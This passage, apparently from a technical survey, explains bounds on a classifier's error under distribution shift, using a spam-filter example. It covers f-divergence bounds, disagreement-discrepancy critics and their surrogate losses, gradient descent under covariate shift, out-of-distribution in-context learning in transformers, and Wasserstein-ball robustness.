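Stavropoulos's method for removing the source error from TDS guarantees also removes ε_S(h) here, up to a small constant. It works if the filter h disagrees with each h′ in H on source mail at most slightly more often than h′ misclassifies that mail. Existing algorithms can find such a filter without target data.

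Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, also restrict the other filter in the pair. They compare h only with filters whose source error is at most some limit r, since a filter that does badly on source mail is a poor candidate for h*. The table applies this restriction to Hanneke and Kpotufe's example, with an installed threshold of 0.502.

| Filters compared | Bound on target error |
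|---|---|
| Any two filters in H | 50.1% |
| The installed filter and any other | 25.2% |
| The installed filter and those with source error up to 0.1% | 0.3% |
| (True target error) | 0.2% |

The last step depends on the choice of r. If r is too small, the set may exclude h*, and the lowest joint error within the set is then larger than λ. The provider cannot detect this without target labels.

Wang and Mao use f-divergences, a family that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. One of their bounds replaces disc_h with √(2·KL_h). For error rates, KL_h is the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence, over all h′, between two biased coins. The first coin comes up heads as often as h and h′ disagree on target mail, and the second as often as they disagree on source mail. Pinsker's inequality implies that √(2·KL_h) is at least twice disc_h, so this bound is looser than the simple one. In the example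 it gives 54%, while their restricted version, which has no square root, gives about 0.3%.

Their experiments use the divergence as a training objective, as domain-adversarial networks do. On the Office-Home images, average target accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 68.5% for an earlier f-divergence method and 68.1% for margin disparity discrepancy. The results don't include values of the bound itself.

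### Training a critic

All of these bounds contain λ, and all of them require a search for a worst case that is usually intractable. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace both with a single assumption. For two classifiers h and c, they define the disagreement discrepancy

Δ(h, c) = ε_T(h, c) − ε_S(h, c)

If one labelling function f is correct in both domains, then by definition

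ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, f)

Nobody knows Δ(h, f) without target labels. But nobody chose f to make h fail, either. It should therefore be possible to train a classifier c, called the critic, that does more damage than the truth does, so that Δ(h, f) ≤ Δ(h, c). That inequality is the assumption. The method works as follows:

1. Freeze the trained network and compute its features, or its logits (the scores it gives each class before turning them into probabilities), for source and target inputs.
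2. Train a linear classifier on these numbers to reproduce h's predictions on source inputs and avoid them on target inputs.
3. Repeat this with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
4. Measure the source error of h and its discrepancy with the critic on held-out data.

With n_S labelled source and n_T unlabelled target inputs in the holdouts, the bound is

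ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, c) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, if the assumption holds. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, applied to one fixed pair of classifiers. For 6,000 emails from each domain and δ = 0.05, it is 0.035. The corresponding margin in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, for a linear classifier with 1,600 features, was 8.96.

The link and attachment filters are a best case for the method. If the provider has installed the attachment filter, the link filter is a perfect critic because it agrees with the installed filter on all source mail and disagrees with it on all target mail. The bound is then 1, which is the true error.

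A low bound relies on a preference for simple explanations. Suppose the installed filter would have a low target error whichever simple rule consistent with the source labels were the true one. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the filter's error is then probably low, because it could be high only if the true rule were complicated. They cite experiments in which retraining only a network's last, linear layer was enough for good accuracy after a shift, which suggests that a linear rule on the network's features can come close to the true rule.

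### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image collections. The shifts include new subtypes of familiar classes, satellite photos from later years, tissue samples from other hospitals, drawings in place of photos, and digitally corrupted pictures. They trained some networks on source data alone and others with one of four adaptation methods, two of which are domain-adversarial.

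They compared the bound with four estimators of target error that use unlabelled target data but come with no guarantee:

- Average confidence uses the network's mean confidence on target inputs as its estimated accuracy.
- Difference of confidences adds the drop in mean confidence between source and target to the source error.
- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds the confidence level below which the share of held-out source inputs equals the source error. The share of target inputs below that level is the estimate. If a filter errs on 2% of source mail, 2% of that mail has a confidence below 0.7, and 9% of the new user's mail does too, the estimate is 9%.
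- Confidence optimal transport (COT) computes the earth mover's distance between the predicted probabilities on target inputs and the true labels of source inputs.

The table covers the networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, with δ = 0.01. Distances are in percentage points.

| Method | Average distance from true error | Share of cases at or above true error | Average shortfall in the other cases |
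|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 11.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16.7% | 12.2 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 |
| COT | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.5 |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Critic on logits, no margin | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |

The bound with a critic on logits held in 98.9% of cases and was on average about 15 points above the true error. A network with a true error of 20% would typically get a bound of around 35%, which is loose but still informative. The bound stayed valid and below 1 even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%. Part of the looseness comes from small samples, since some target sets have only 68 images, and for those the margin alone is at least 18 points.

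The estimators come closer to the true error on average but usually underestimate it. Their estimates were above the true error in 12% to 30% of cases, whereas an estimator with errors equally likely in either direction would be above it about half the time. The underestimate also grows with the true error, so the estimators are least reliable when the shift does the most harm.

A simple correction removes much of this optimism. Rosenfeld and Garg added a constant to each estimate, large enough to cover 95% of cases on ten of the collections, and tested it on the eleventh. ATC and COT then each covered 94.4% of cases, at average distances of 15.0 and 14.0 points. These two figures don't support Rosenfeld and Garg's statement that corrected estimators have larger average errors than the critic's bound. The critic's advantage is in the remaining cases, where corrected ATC underestimates the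 error by 8.8 points on average and corrected COT by 6.5. The correction also requires labelled target data from other shifts, and the critic doesn't.

### Making the critic less pessimistic

Where source and target inputs overlap, the critic is trained to agree with h on the source inputs and disagree with it on nearly identical target inputs. Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* that this conflict makes training unstable and the resulting critics too pessimistic. They train a domain classifier and weight each target input by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, so that disagreeing with h in the overlap contributes little to the critic's training objective.

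For critics on logits, this reduced the average distance between the bound and the true error from 15.3 to 11.9 points. But the bound held in 93.4% of cases, down from 98.9%, although with δ = 0.01 it should fail in only about 1%.

Their additional assumption can fail in simple cases. It requires that the part of the overlap where h and the true rule disagree has no more probability under the target than under the source. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's example, all of the new user's scores lie within the overlap, but the filter with threshold 0.502 errs on 0.1% of source mail and 0.2% of target mail because a larger share of the target's mail is near the boundary.

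### Inconsistent losses

A critic may also disagree with h too little on target inputs because of how it was trained. Gradient methods cannot maximise a count of disagreements directly, so Rosenfeld and Garg minimise a smooth substitute. It combines cross-entropy on source inputs (minus the logarithm of the probability that the critic gives to h's label) with a "disagreement loss" on target inputs, which increases as the critic's logit for h's label rises relative to the average of its other logits.

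A substitute of this kind is Bayes consistent if minimizing it over all possible functions always maximizes the disagreement discrepancy. In December 2025, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that this substitute is inconsistent whenever there are more than two classes. The same is true of a similar substitute by Ginsberg and coauthors, which researchers use to detect harmful shifts.

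Suppose there are ten classes, and one group of images makes up 40% of the source and 50% of the target. A critic should disagree with h on this group, because that adds 50 points to target disagreement and only 40 to source disagreement. But with K classes, the critic that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's loss agrees with h wherever an input is more than K/(2K − 2) times as likely in the source as in the target. For ten classes this limit is 0.56, and the ratio here is 0.8. The critic therefore agrees with h on the whole group and misses 10 points of discrepancy, even with unlimited data and perfect training. The resulting bound may be too low.

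With two classes the limit is 1 and the problem disappears, so an ordinary spam filter is unaffected.

Marchant and colleagues propose the disagreement loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to h's label, to mirror the cross-entropy −log p on the source. They state that the new combination is consistent for any number of classes, but their proof assumes that the most probable class always has probability above one half, which is true only with two classes. For the group of images above, the combined loss is lowest at p = 0.8/1.8 = 0.44, however the critic divides the other 0.56. The critic disagrees with h, as it should, if it puts all of the 0.56 on one class, but it agrees with h if it spreads the 0.56 evenly over nine classes, because h's label is then still the most probable. Minimizing the new loss can therefore produce the right critic, which minimizing the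 old one could not, but does not guarantee it. Making the critic choose its most probable other class whenever p is below one half would fix this.

The new loss finds stronger critics in practice. Marchant and colleagues repeated the experiments of Rosenfeld and Garg, and the new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. For networks with domain-adversarial training, the bound failed in 6 cases, down from 13. When δ was small, the bound still failed more often than it should with both losses.

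Stronger critics also mean higher bounds. The next table shows some results for networks that they trained themselves on source data.

| Shift | True error | Bound, older loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, altered colour saturation | 8.8% | 15.4% | 37.6% |
| Entity-13, new subtypes of each class | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| Satellite photos from 2013–16 | 41.5% | 71.2% | 88.3% |
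| CIFAR-100, altered contrast | 33.0% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Product photos to clip art | 61.9% | 100% | 100% |

Across all the shifts in this experiment, the bounds average about 32 points above the true error with the older loss and 41 with the new one. Both gaps are much larger than the 15 points that Rosenfeld and Garg measured on a different mix of shifts and training methods. Seven of the bounds with the new loss are vacuous, and the one for Entity-13 is below the true error. Marchant and colleagues ran each case only once and caution against reading much into single results.

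### When the critic is too weak

We can work out how far the bound can fail by combining it with the centred bound above. Let C be the class of critics, and define disc_h and λ relative to C. Apart from sampling error,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, c) + [ disc_h − Δ(h, c) ] + λ

The provider computes the first two terms. The true error can therefore exceed the computed bound by at most the shortfall of the search (the term in square brackets) plus λ. This holds without Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption, but the provider cannot measure the shortfall or λ.

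The example of odd and even scores shows that the limit can be exact. For the filter that marks nothing, the best threshold critic gives a bound of 1/6, and the true error of 1 exceeds it by exactly λ. This gap remains even with a perfect search because no threshold comes close to the true rule. Mishra and Liu likewise add λ to their general bound to cover labelling rules that differ between the domains. If the new user reverses every label but receives the same mail as everyone else, Δ(h, c) is 0 for every critic, so no improvement in training would help.

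Domain-adversarial training limits the discrepancy a critic can reach. A critic c with discrepancy Δ also gives a domain classifier, which labels an input "source" if h and c agree on it and "target" if they don't. If the domains are equally common, this classifier is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. If the best domain classifier on the aligned features is right only 60% of the time, no critic of this kind can have a discrepancy above 0.2, whatever the true error is. In Zhao and colleagues' example of aligned features with opposite labels, every critic has a discrepancy of 0, and the bound is 0 for a filter that is always wrong.

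Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this weakness and observed it in networks trained with domain-adversarial methods. With a critic on the logits, the bound held in 75.0% of cases and fell short of the true error by an average of 5.3 points in the rest. With a critic on the full features, it held in every case but was an average of 19 points from the true error.

Choosing between features and logits determines how strong the critic is. When Rosenfeld and Garg kept fewer and fewer of the main directions of variation in the features, the bounds fell until many became invalid. They noticed a warning sign that can be checked without target labels. A critic with too few features learns to agree with h on the source slowly and unevenly, while a sufficiently strong one does so almost at once. A score based on this pattern was roughly linearly related to the gap between the bound and the true error, but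 it is only a rule of thumb.

A large discrepancy is informative even if the search didn't find the largest one. The search has still found a critic that mostly agrees with h on source inputs, and h would do badly on the target if that critic's labels were correct. The provider then needs some reason to reject the critic. A small discrepancy may mean only that the search missed a critic that disagrees with h more on the target.

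With target labels, one can check the assumption afterwards. Apart from sampling error, the assumption holds exactly when the bound does, so a true error far enough below the bound shows that the assumption held. Rosenfeld and Garg did this for shifts with at least 500 target images and networks without domain-adversarial training, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. They confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of these cases with critics on features and 25.7% with critics on logits. In the other cases, the true error was too close to the bound for the sample to show whether the assumption held.

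## How is gradient descent analysed when there are no target samples?

A provider often has to finish its filter before the new user has received any mail, so it trains the filter on source emails alone. Without target inputs, the provider can't estimate the HΔH-divergence or W₁. The HΔH bound still holds for the finished filter, but the provider can't calculate it.

Even if the divergence were known, the bound would add the same amount to the source error of every member of H, however the provider found its filter. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, returns one member, which depends on the starting point, step size and stopping time. For linear models with squared loss, we can calculate the target error exactly by following the steps of gradient descent, provided that we assume the properties of the target distribution that we would otherwise estimate from samples.

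### The error after t steps

Suppose a model gives each email a spam score w·x, the sum of its features x multiplied by weights w. The reader's own score is w*·x plus noise that averages zero, with the same w* in both domains. Let H_S = E_S[x xᵀ] be the second-moment matrix of the source inputs, whose diagonal entries are the average squares of the features. H_T is the same matrix for the target. (Neither has anything to do with the hypothesis class H.)

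Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. With unlimited source data, the gradient of half the mean squared error is H_S(w − w*), so a step of size η gives

w_{t+1} = w_t − η H_S (w_t − w*)

Subtracting w* from both sides shows that each step multiplies the remaining error by I − ηH_S. After t steps,

w_t − w* = (I − ηH_S)^t (w_0 − w*)

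The excess risk is the model's mean squared error minus that of w*. The noise cancels, which leaves

R_T(w) = (w − w*)ᵀ H_T (w − w*)

in the target, and the same expression with H_S in the source. The path of the weights depends only on the source. The target determines how much each remaining error costs.

For example, suppose the second feature is the amount of German in an email, which varies much less among the current users than it does for the new user. With H_S = diag(1, 0.01), H_T = I, w_0 = (0, 0), w* = (1, 1) and η = 1, gradient descent corrects the first weight in one step, but the error in the second shrinks by only 1% per step.

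| Steps | Source excess risk | Target excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.0098 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.0013 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.00002 | 0.0024 |

The first step removes 99% of the source excess risk but only about half of the target excess risk. A provider that monitored the source error might therefore stop after this step.

In this example, R_T(w) is at most 100 times R_S(w), because the target variance in every direction is at most 100 times the source variance. Hanneke and Kpotufe's transfer exponent describes this kind of guarantee, here with ρ = 1 and C = 100. With enough source data and enough steps, the target excess risk goes to zero.

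### A feature that never varies in the source

Now suppose the current users receive no German, so the second source variance is 0. Gradient descent from zero never changes the second weight and converges to (1, 0). This solution has a source excess risk of 0 and a target excess risk of 1, and neither more source data nor more steps will change that.

A uniform analysis gives a much larger number. Let the class contain all models whose weight vector has length at most 2. The models (0, 2) and (0, −2) make the same predictions on every source email, but their average squared difference on target mail is 16. The discrepancy distance is therefore 16, and so is the resulting bound on target excess risk for any model that is perfect on the source. Neither of these two models fits the source. The models that fit it have weights (1, c) with |c| ≤ √3, and the worst of them has a target excess risk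 of 7.5, while gradient descent from zero converges to the one with c = 0.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, call bounds that add a divergence "very pessimistic" for this kind of reason. The choice of algorithm can matter even without distribution shift. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) gives cases in which gradient descent provably generalises better than drawing random weights repeatedly until a draw fits the training data. A bound that holds for every model in the class can't explain this difference.

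But the figure of 1 also depends on three quantities from outside the source data, namely the starting point, w* and H_T. If gradient descent had started at (0, −1), the target excess risk would be 4, and if it had started at (0, 1), it would be 0. If w* were (1, 3), the result from zero would be 9. Doubling the amount of German in every target email would multiply any of these figures by four. The provider knows only the starting point, so the calculation uses assumptions about H_T and w* in place of target samples.

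Assuming a shared w* is also stronger than assuming covariate shift. Suppose the labelling rule is y = x² in both domains, every source input is 1 and every target input is 3. The rule is the same, but the best linear model has weight 1 in the source and 3 in the target. A model trained on the source therefore predicts 3 for the target inputs, whose correct label is 9.

### One noisy example at a time

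Real training uses a finite number of noisy labels. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses one example or a small batch instead of the full average. Wu and colleagues analyse SGD that uses each example once and lowers its step size at intervals. They bound the target excess risk of the final weights from above and below, and these bounds agree up to constants if the labels are noisy enough relative to the signal.

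Suppose that H_S and H_T have the same principal directions, with source variance s_i and target variance t_i in direction i. Let m_S be the number of source examples, σ² the noise variance and τ = η·m_S. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the target excess risk is the error left over from the noiseless calculation plus

(σ²/m_S) · Σ_i t_i · min( 1/s_i , τ² s_i )

SGD runs long enough to learn only the directions with s_i above 1/τ, and each of these contributes noise in proportion to t_i/s_i. The weights barely move in the other directions, so those directions add little noise but keep most of their initial error.

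With H_S = diag(1, 0.01), H_T = I and enough data to learn both weights, the sum is 1 + 100 = 101. Training on target data would give 1 + 1 = 2. The provider therefore needs about 50 source examples to match one target example.

The paper's best-known result, which covers a much larger class of problems, is that about N² source examples and no target examples can do as well as N target examples. The square comes from the bound on the noise. For every s_i, min(1/s_i, τ²s_i) is at most τ, so the noise is at most σ²τ/m_S times the total target variance. To learn every direction that can be learned from N target examples, τ has to grow in proportion to N. The noise must also fall to about 1/N, which requires m_S of order N².

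The theorem assumes that the source and target share w* and principal directions, and that the source varies enough in the directions a model could learn from N target examples. It also assumes the step size that minimises target excess risk, which a provider without target samples cannot find by testing.

Wu and colleagues simulated problems with 200 features in which the source and target variances decreased at similar rates. They then reversed the order of the source's k largest variances, so the most important direction for the target became a weak one in the source.

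| k | Target variance ÷ source variance in the first direction | Training on source data alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | Matches training on target data |
| 10 | 100 | Clearly worse, but a little target data closes the gap |
| 20 | 400 | Far worse, and fine-tuning needs nearly as much target data as starting from scratch |

These simulations also used the best step size for each method. The provider would see similar source data in all three cases, since reversing the order only changes which features have the large variances.

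### When the step size need not depend on the target

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, partly solve the problem of choosing a step size. They assume that w* lies in a known ellipsoid, for example that its length is at most 1. They prove a lower bound on the worst-case target excess risk of any learner, even one given both H_S and H_T, and construct a learner that uses both to match the bound up to constants. They also show that SGD, which is not given H_T, comes within logarithmic factors of the bound for a family of targets.

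One case the theorem covers has source variance i^(−2) and target variance i^(−2(1+r)) in the i-th direction, with w* of length at most 1. The source and target variances are the same when r = 0, and if r is negative, the target puts more weight on directions in which the source hardly varies. Suppose SGD learns the first k directions from n examples and leaves the rest near zero. For r between −1 and ½, the unlearned directions add at most about k^(−2(1+r)) to the target error, and noise in the learned directions adds about k^(1−2r)/n. These two amounts are equal when k³ = n.

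The stopping point k = n^(1/3) does not depend on the exponent r, so the provider can choose a step size that stops there without knowing which of these targets it will face. The resulting error still depends on r. With a million source examples, k is 100, and the excess risk is of order 1/10,000 for r = 0 but 1/100 for r = −½. The provider cannot determine from the source data which figure applies. Adding momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, gives near-optimal results for some harder cases where w* can be larger in the weak directions.

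Liu and colleagues also describe a target on which progress seems to stall. If the first 100 directions matter equally in the target, the worst-case guarantee stays flat until n reaches about 100³, or one million, and then falls quickly, while the source excess risk declines steadily throughout. They compare this with the sudden improvements of large language models on some tasks. The plateau describes the worst w*, whose weight lies entirely in directions not yet learned. If that weight were spread evenly over the 100 directions, the error would fall gradually.

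Both of these analyses use each example once. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, let SGD return repeatedly to a fixed training set, and they calculate the error over time instead of bounding it. For linear regression from zero with Gaussian inputs, their formula is

R(t) = w*ᵀ e^(−tĤ_S) H_T e^(−tĤ_S) w* + χ ∫₀ᵗ Tr[ e^(−2(t−u)Ĥ_S) Ĥ_S H_T ] L(u) du

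Here Ĥ_S is the second-moment matrix of the training sample, L(u) is the training loss at time u, and χ is the step size divided by the batch size. The formula absorbs label noise into w* and the two matrices. The first term is the earlier calculation in continuous time instead of separate steps. The second term adds up the noise from every batch so far, after later training has reduced it. H_T appears in both terms, but again only as a weight on errors that the source determines.

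Atanasov and colleagues then use random matrix theory to approximate these terms when there are many features and examples. They do the same for random-feature models, in which a fixed random layer transforms the inputs and training adjusts only the layer after it. The derivation relies on a simplified model of SGD, which they support with earlier evidence but do not fully prove. The provider would still have to assume values for H_T and w* to plot the target error curve.

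### Transformers outside their training distribution

Several analyses from 2025 and 2026 extend this approach to small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Most study in-context learning, where a prompt contains solved examples and a new query, and the model answers the query without any change to its weights. In the results below, gradient descent trains the model without target data, but the test prompts contain labelled examples from the target, so the model has more information about the target than our provider's filter would.

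Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, train a single layer of softmax attention. This layer scores each example in the prompt against the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and predicts the weighted average of the examples' labels. The training inputs are K perpendicular unit vectors v_1, …, v_K, and the labels come from a random linear function that changes with every prompt. The target has K different perpendicular unit vectors u_1, …, u_K. After training, the score of an example u_j for a query u_k is

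c · [ u_jᵀ P u_k − (u_j·v̄)(u_k·v̄) ]

where P projects onto the space spanned by the training vectors, v̄ is the unit vector in the direction of their average, and c is larger the longer the training. The target error follows exactly from these scores.

If the target vectors are perpendicular to all the training vectors, every score is 0 and the model averages the labels in the prompt. With K = 10, its mean squared error is 0.9, compared with 1.0 for always answering zero.

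The model can also fail when the training and target vectors span the same space. Suppose the training vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rotating both by 45 degrees gives the target vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The first target vector is v̄, so its scores are all 0 and the model averages the two labels. The model does as well on the second as on the training vectors.

The reason is the same as for the German feature. Gradient descent never adjusts the weight on the component along v̄, because that component is the same for all the training vectors. The weight would add the same number to every score, which leaves the softmax weights and the training loss unchanged. To predict the target error, we need to know all the target vectors. The theorem also assumes that they are perpendicular and equally common in the prompt, and that the random functions come from the same distribution as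 in training.

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) studies a transformer that learns to run gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, writing out one step at a time. The transformer's target error is small if every eigenvalue of the target's covariance matrix lies between δ/η and (2 − δ)/η for some constant δ > 0. This condition follows from the earlier formula, with the target's matrix in place of H_S. Each step multiplies the error in a direction with eigenvalue h by 1 − ηh. Under the condition, this factor lies between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ, so the error shrinks in every direction. With η = 1 and δ = 0.1, the condition requires eigenvalues between 0.1 and 1.9. The error would shrink very slowly in a direction with eigenvalue 0.01, and would grow in one with an eigenvalue above 2.

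Other papers make different assumptions about the target. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) applies one trained layer repeatedly and proves a guarantee for target inputs with any log-concave distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon et al., 2025) studies linear attention on regression tasks whose weight vectors lie in a subspace. A model trained on tasks from one subspace does not generalise to others, but a model trained on a union of subspaces can generalise to all the angles between them, including those with zero probability in training. The target weight vectors must still lie in the span of the training subspaces. For example, a model trained on weight vectors from two perpendicular lines can generalise to diagonal vectors in the plane that the lines span.

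*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that does not use in-context learning and whose attention depends only on position. The labels come from a "teacher" that averages certain columns of the input, applies a linear map and possibly an activation function, and adds noise. The training inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in every direction, so every part of the teacher affects the training loss. The transformer recovers all of the teacher's parameters, and its excess training loss falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps. On a broad class of target distributions, its loss is then close to the teacher's, which is low only if the teacher's rule also fits the target.

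How a network represents its weights can also affect whether it generalises. *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can handle sentences it has never seen if its weights take a particular form. In the paper's experiments, transformers trained by gradient descent without that form were unlikely to generalise to new sentences.

### Assuming a Wasserstein radius

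The provider could assume that the target lies within some distance of the source and prepare for the worst case, instead of specifying H_T. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, consider every distribution of input-label pairs within a Wasserstein distance r of the source, a set called a Wasserstein ball. The learner chooses the model with the lowest worst-case risk over the ball. If a model's loss is L-Lipschitz, its worst-case risk is at most L·r above its source risk and at most 2L·r above its actual risk on any target in the ball.

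We can apply the same idea to the linear example using W₂, the square root of the least average squared distance that probability must move. The triangle inequality for root-mean-square averages gives

√R_T(w) ≤ √R_S(w) + ‖w − w*‖ · W₂(D_S, D_T)

When the source contains no German, gradient descent ends with R_S = 0 and ‖w − w*‖ = 1. If W₂ is at most 0.1, the target excess risk is at most 0.01. This bound uses the W₂ radius instead of an assumption about H_T, but it still requires a limit on the distance from w to w*.

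Lee and Raginsky illustrate how the radius affects the choice of model. The source is uniform on [0, 1], and there are two models. The first has a loss of 1 everywhere, and the second has no loss below 1 and a loss of α from 1 upwards. Ordinary training always selects the second. But a distribution within a W₁ radius of 0.01 of the source can have 14% of its probability at the point 1. If α = 100, this gives the second model a risk of 14, so robust training selects the first.

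That decision is good if the target is uniform on [0.05, 1.05], where the second model's risk would be 5, although this target lies outside the assumed ball. If the target is the same as the source, the cautious choice incurs an unnecessary loss of 1. With full knowledge of the source, the choice changes at a radius of 0.00005, but the provider cannot determine from source data whether to set the radius above or below that value.

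If unlabelled target emails arrive, Lee and Raginsky use them to set the radius. They compute the Wasserstein distance between the source and target inputs and add a margin for each sample. These margins shrink slowly in high dimensions, but for W₁ the 1/√n margin from Hoeffding's inequality would also suffice.

The ball is defined over pairs of inputs and labels, but unlabelled emails provide only the inputs. Lee and Raginsky therefore assume that the optimal transport plan is an invertible map and that every email keeps its label when it moves. The distance between the pairs then equals the distance between the inputs. In their guarantee for the target, the assumption about labels replaces the joint error term.

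This assumption fails in the threshold example, where scores rise by 0.2 but the correct threshold stays at 0.5. The inputs are 0.2 apart, but the input-label pairs are 0.4 apart if a change of label counts as a distance of 1, because the share of spam also rises from 50% to 70%. A ball with radius 0.2 would not contain the target.

### Learning from several source domains

The provider may also have mail from many users, and could use the differences between them to estimate how different a new user might be. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses several sources to set a Wasserstein ball for each class. The centre is the barycentre, a kind of average distribution with the least total distance to the sources. The radius is the distance from the centre to the furthest source. Suppose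 the spam scores of three users have distributions of the same shape, with averages of 0, 1 and 2. The ball is then centred on the second user's distribution and has a radius of 1. It covers a new user whose scores have a distribution of the same shape and an average of 1.8, but not one with an average of 3.

Such balls can be too large to be useful. On VLCS, a collection of photos from four sources with five classes, every pair of classes could overlap, and a classifier can't separate two classes that might have the same distribution. Wang and colleagues therefore require the worst-case distributions of different classes to stay a minimum distance apart, and they tune that distance on a validation domain. This keeps the classes distinguishable, but training no longer accounts for every target in the balls. Their full method also uses unlabelled target samples at test time.

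As Wang and colleagues note, these methods implicitly assume that the shifts between sources are representative of the shift to the target. If the provider draws its users at random from the same population as future users, we can make this precise with Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose it trains on some users and holds out 50 others. Even if it measures the filter's error on each held-out user exactly, the margin for the average error over all users is 19 percentage points. Collecting more emails from each user would not reduce this margin, because it depends on the number of held-out users.

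Some people can also have high errors even when the average is low. If the average error is 5%, up to a quarter of users could have an error of 20%. And the calculation doesn't cover a user from outside the population, such as the first customer in a new country.

Without target samples, the bound again needs a divergence term. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, bounds the loss on unseen domains by the training loss, a sampling term and a multiple of the average Jensen-Shannon distance between sources and targets. More data reduces the sampling term, but Zheng concedes that the distance cannot be reduced without access to the target. Because of the constant multiplying the distance, the bound is vacuous once the average distance exceeds about 0.35, out of a maximum of 0.83.

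### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose again that the source has no German mail, and that w* is either (1, B) or (1, −B). Every source sample has the same distribution in both cases. If a learner returns c as its second weight, its target excess risk is at least (B − c)² in one case and (B + c)² in the other, and the larger of these is at least B². Gradient descent from zero has a target excess risk of exactly B² in both cases, so no learner has a lower worst-case excess risk.

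A guarantee requires a limit on both B and how much German the new user receives, because the excess risk is B² multiplied by the target's second moment for that feature. We could determine this moment from unlabelled target mail, but not the sign of the weight.

A little German in the source helps only if the sample is large enough. With n source examples, noise variance σ² and source variance s for the feature, its estimated weight has a variance of about σ²/(ns). If s is much smaller than σ²/(nB²), the estimate is too noisy to determine the weight's sign. For any fixed n, the provider must therefore assume a lower limit on s as well. A single German email from the new user with a noiseless label would determine the sign.
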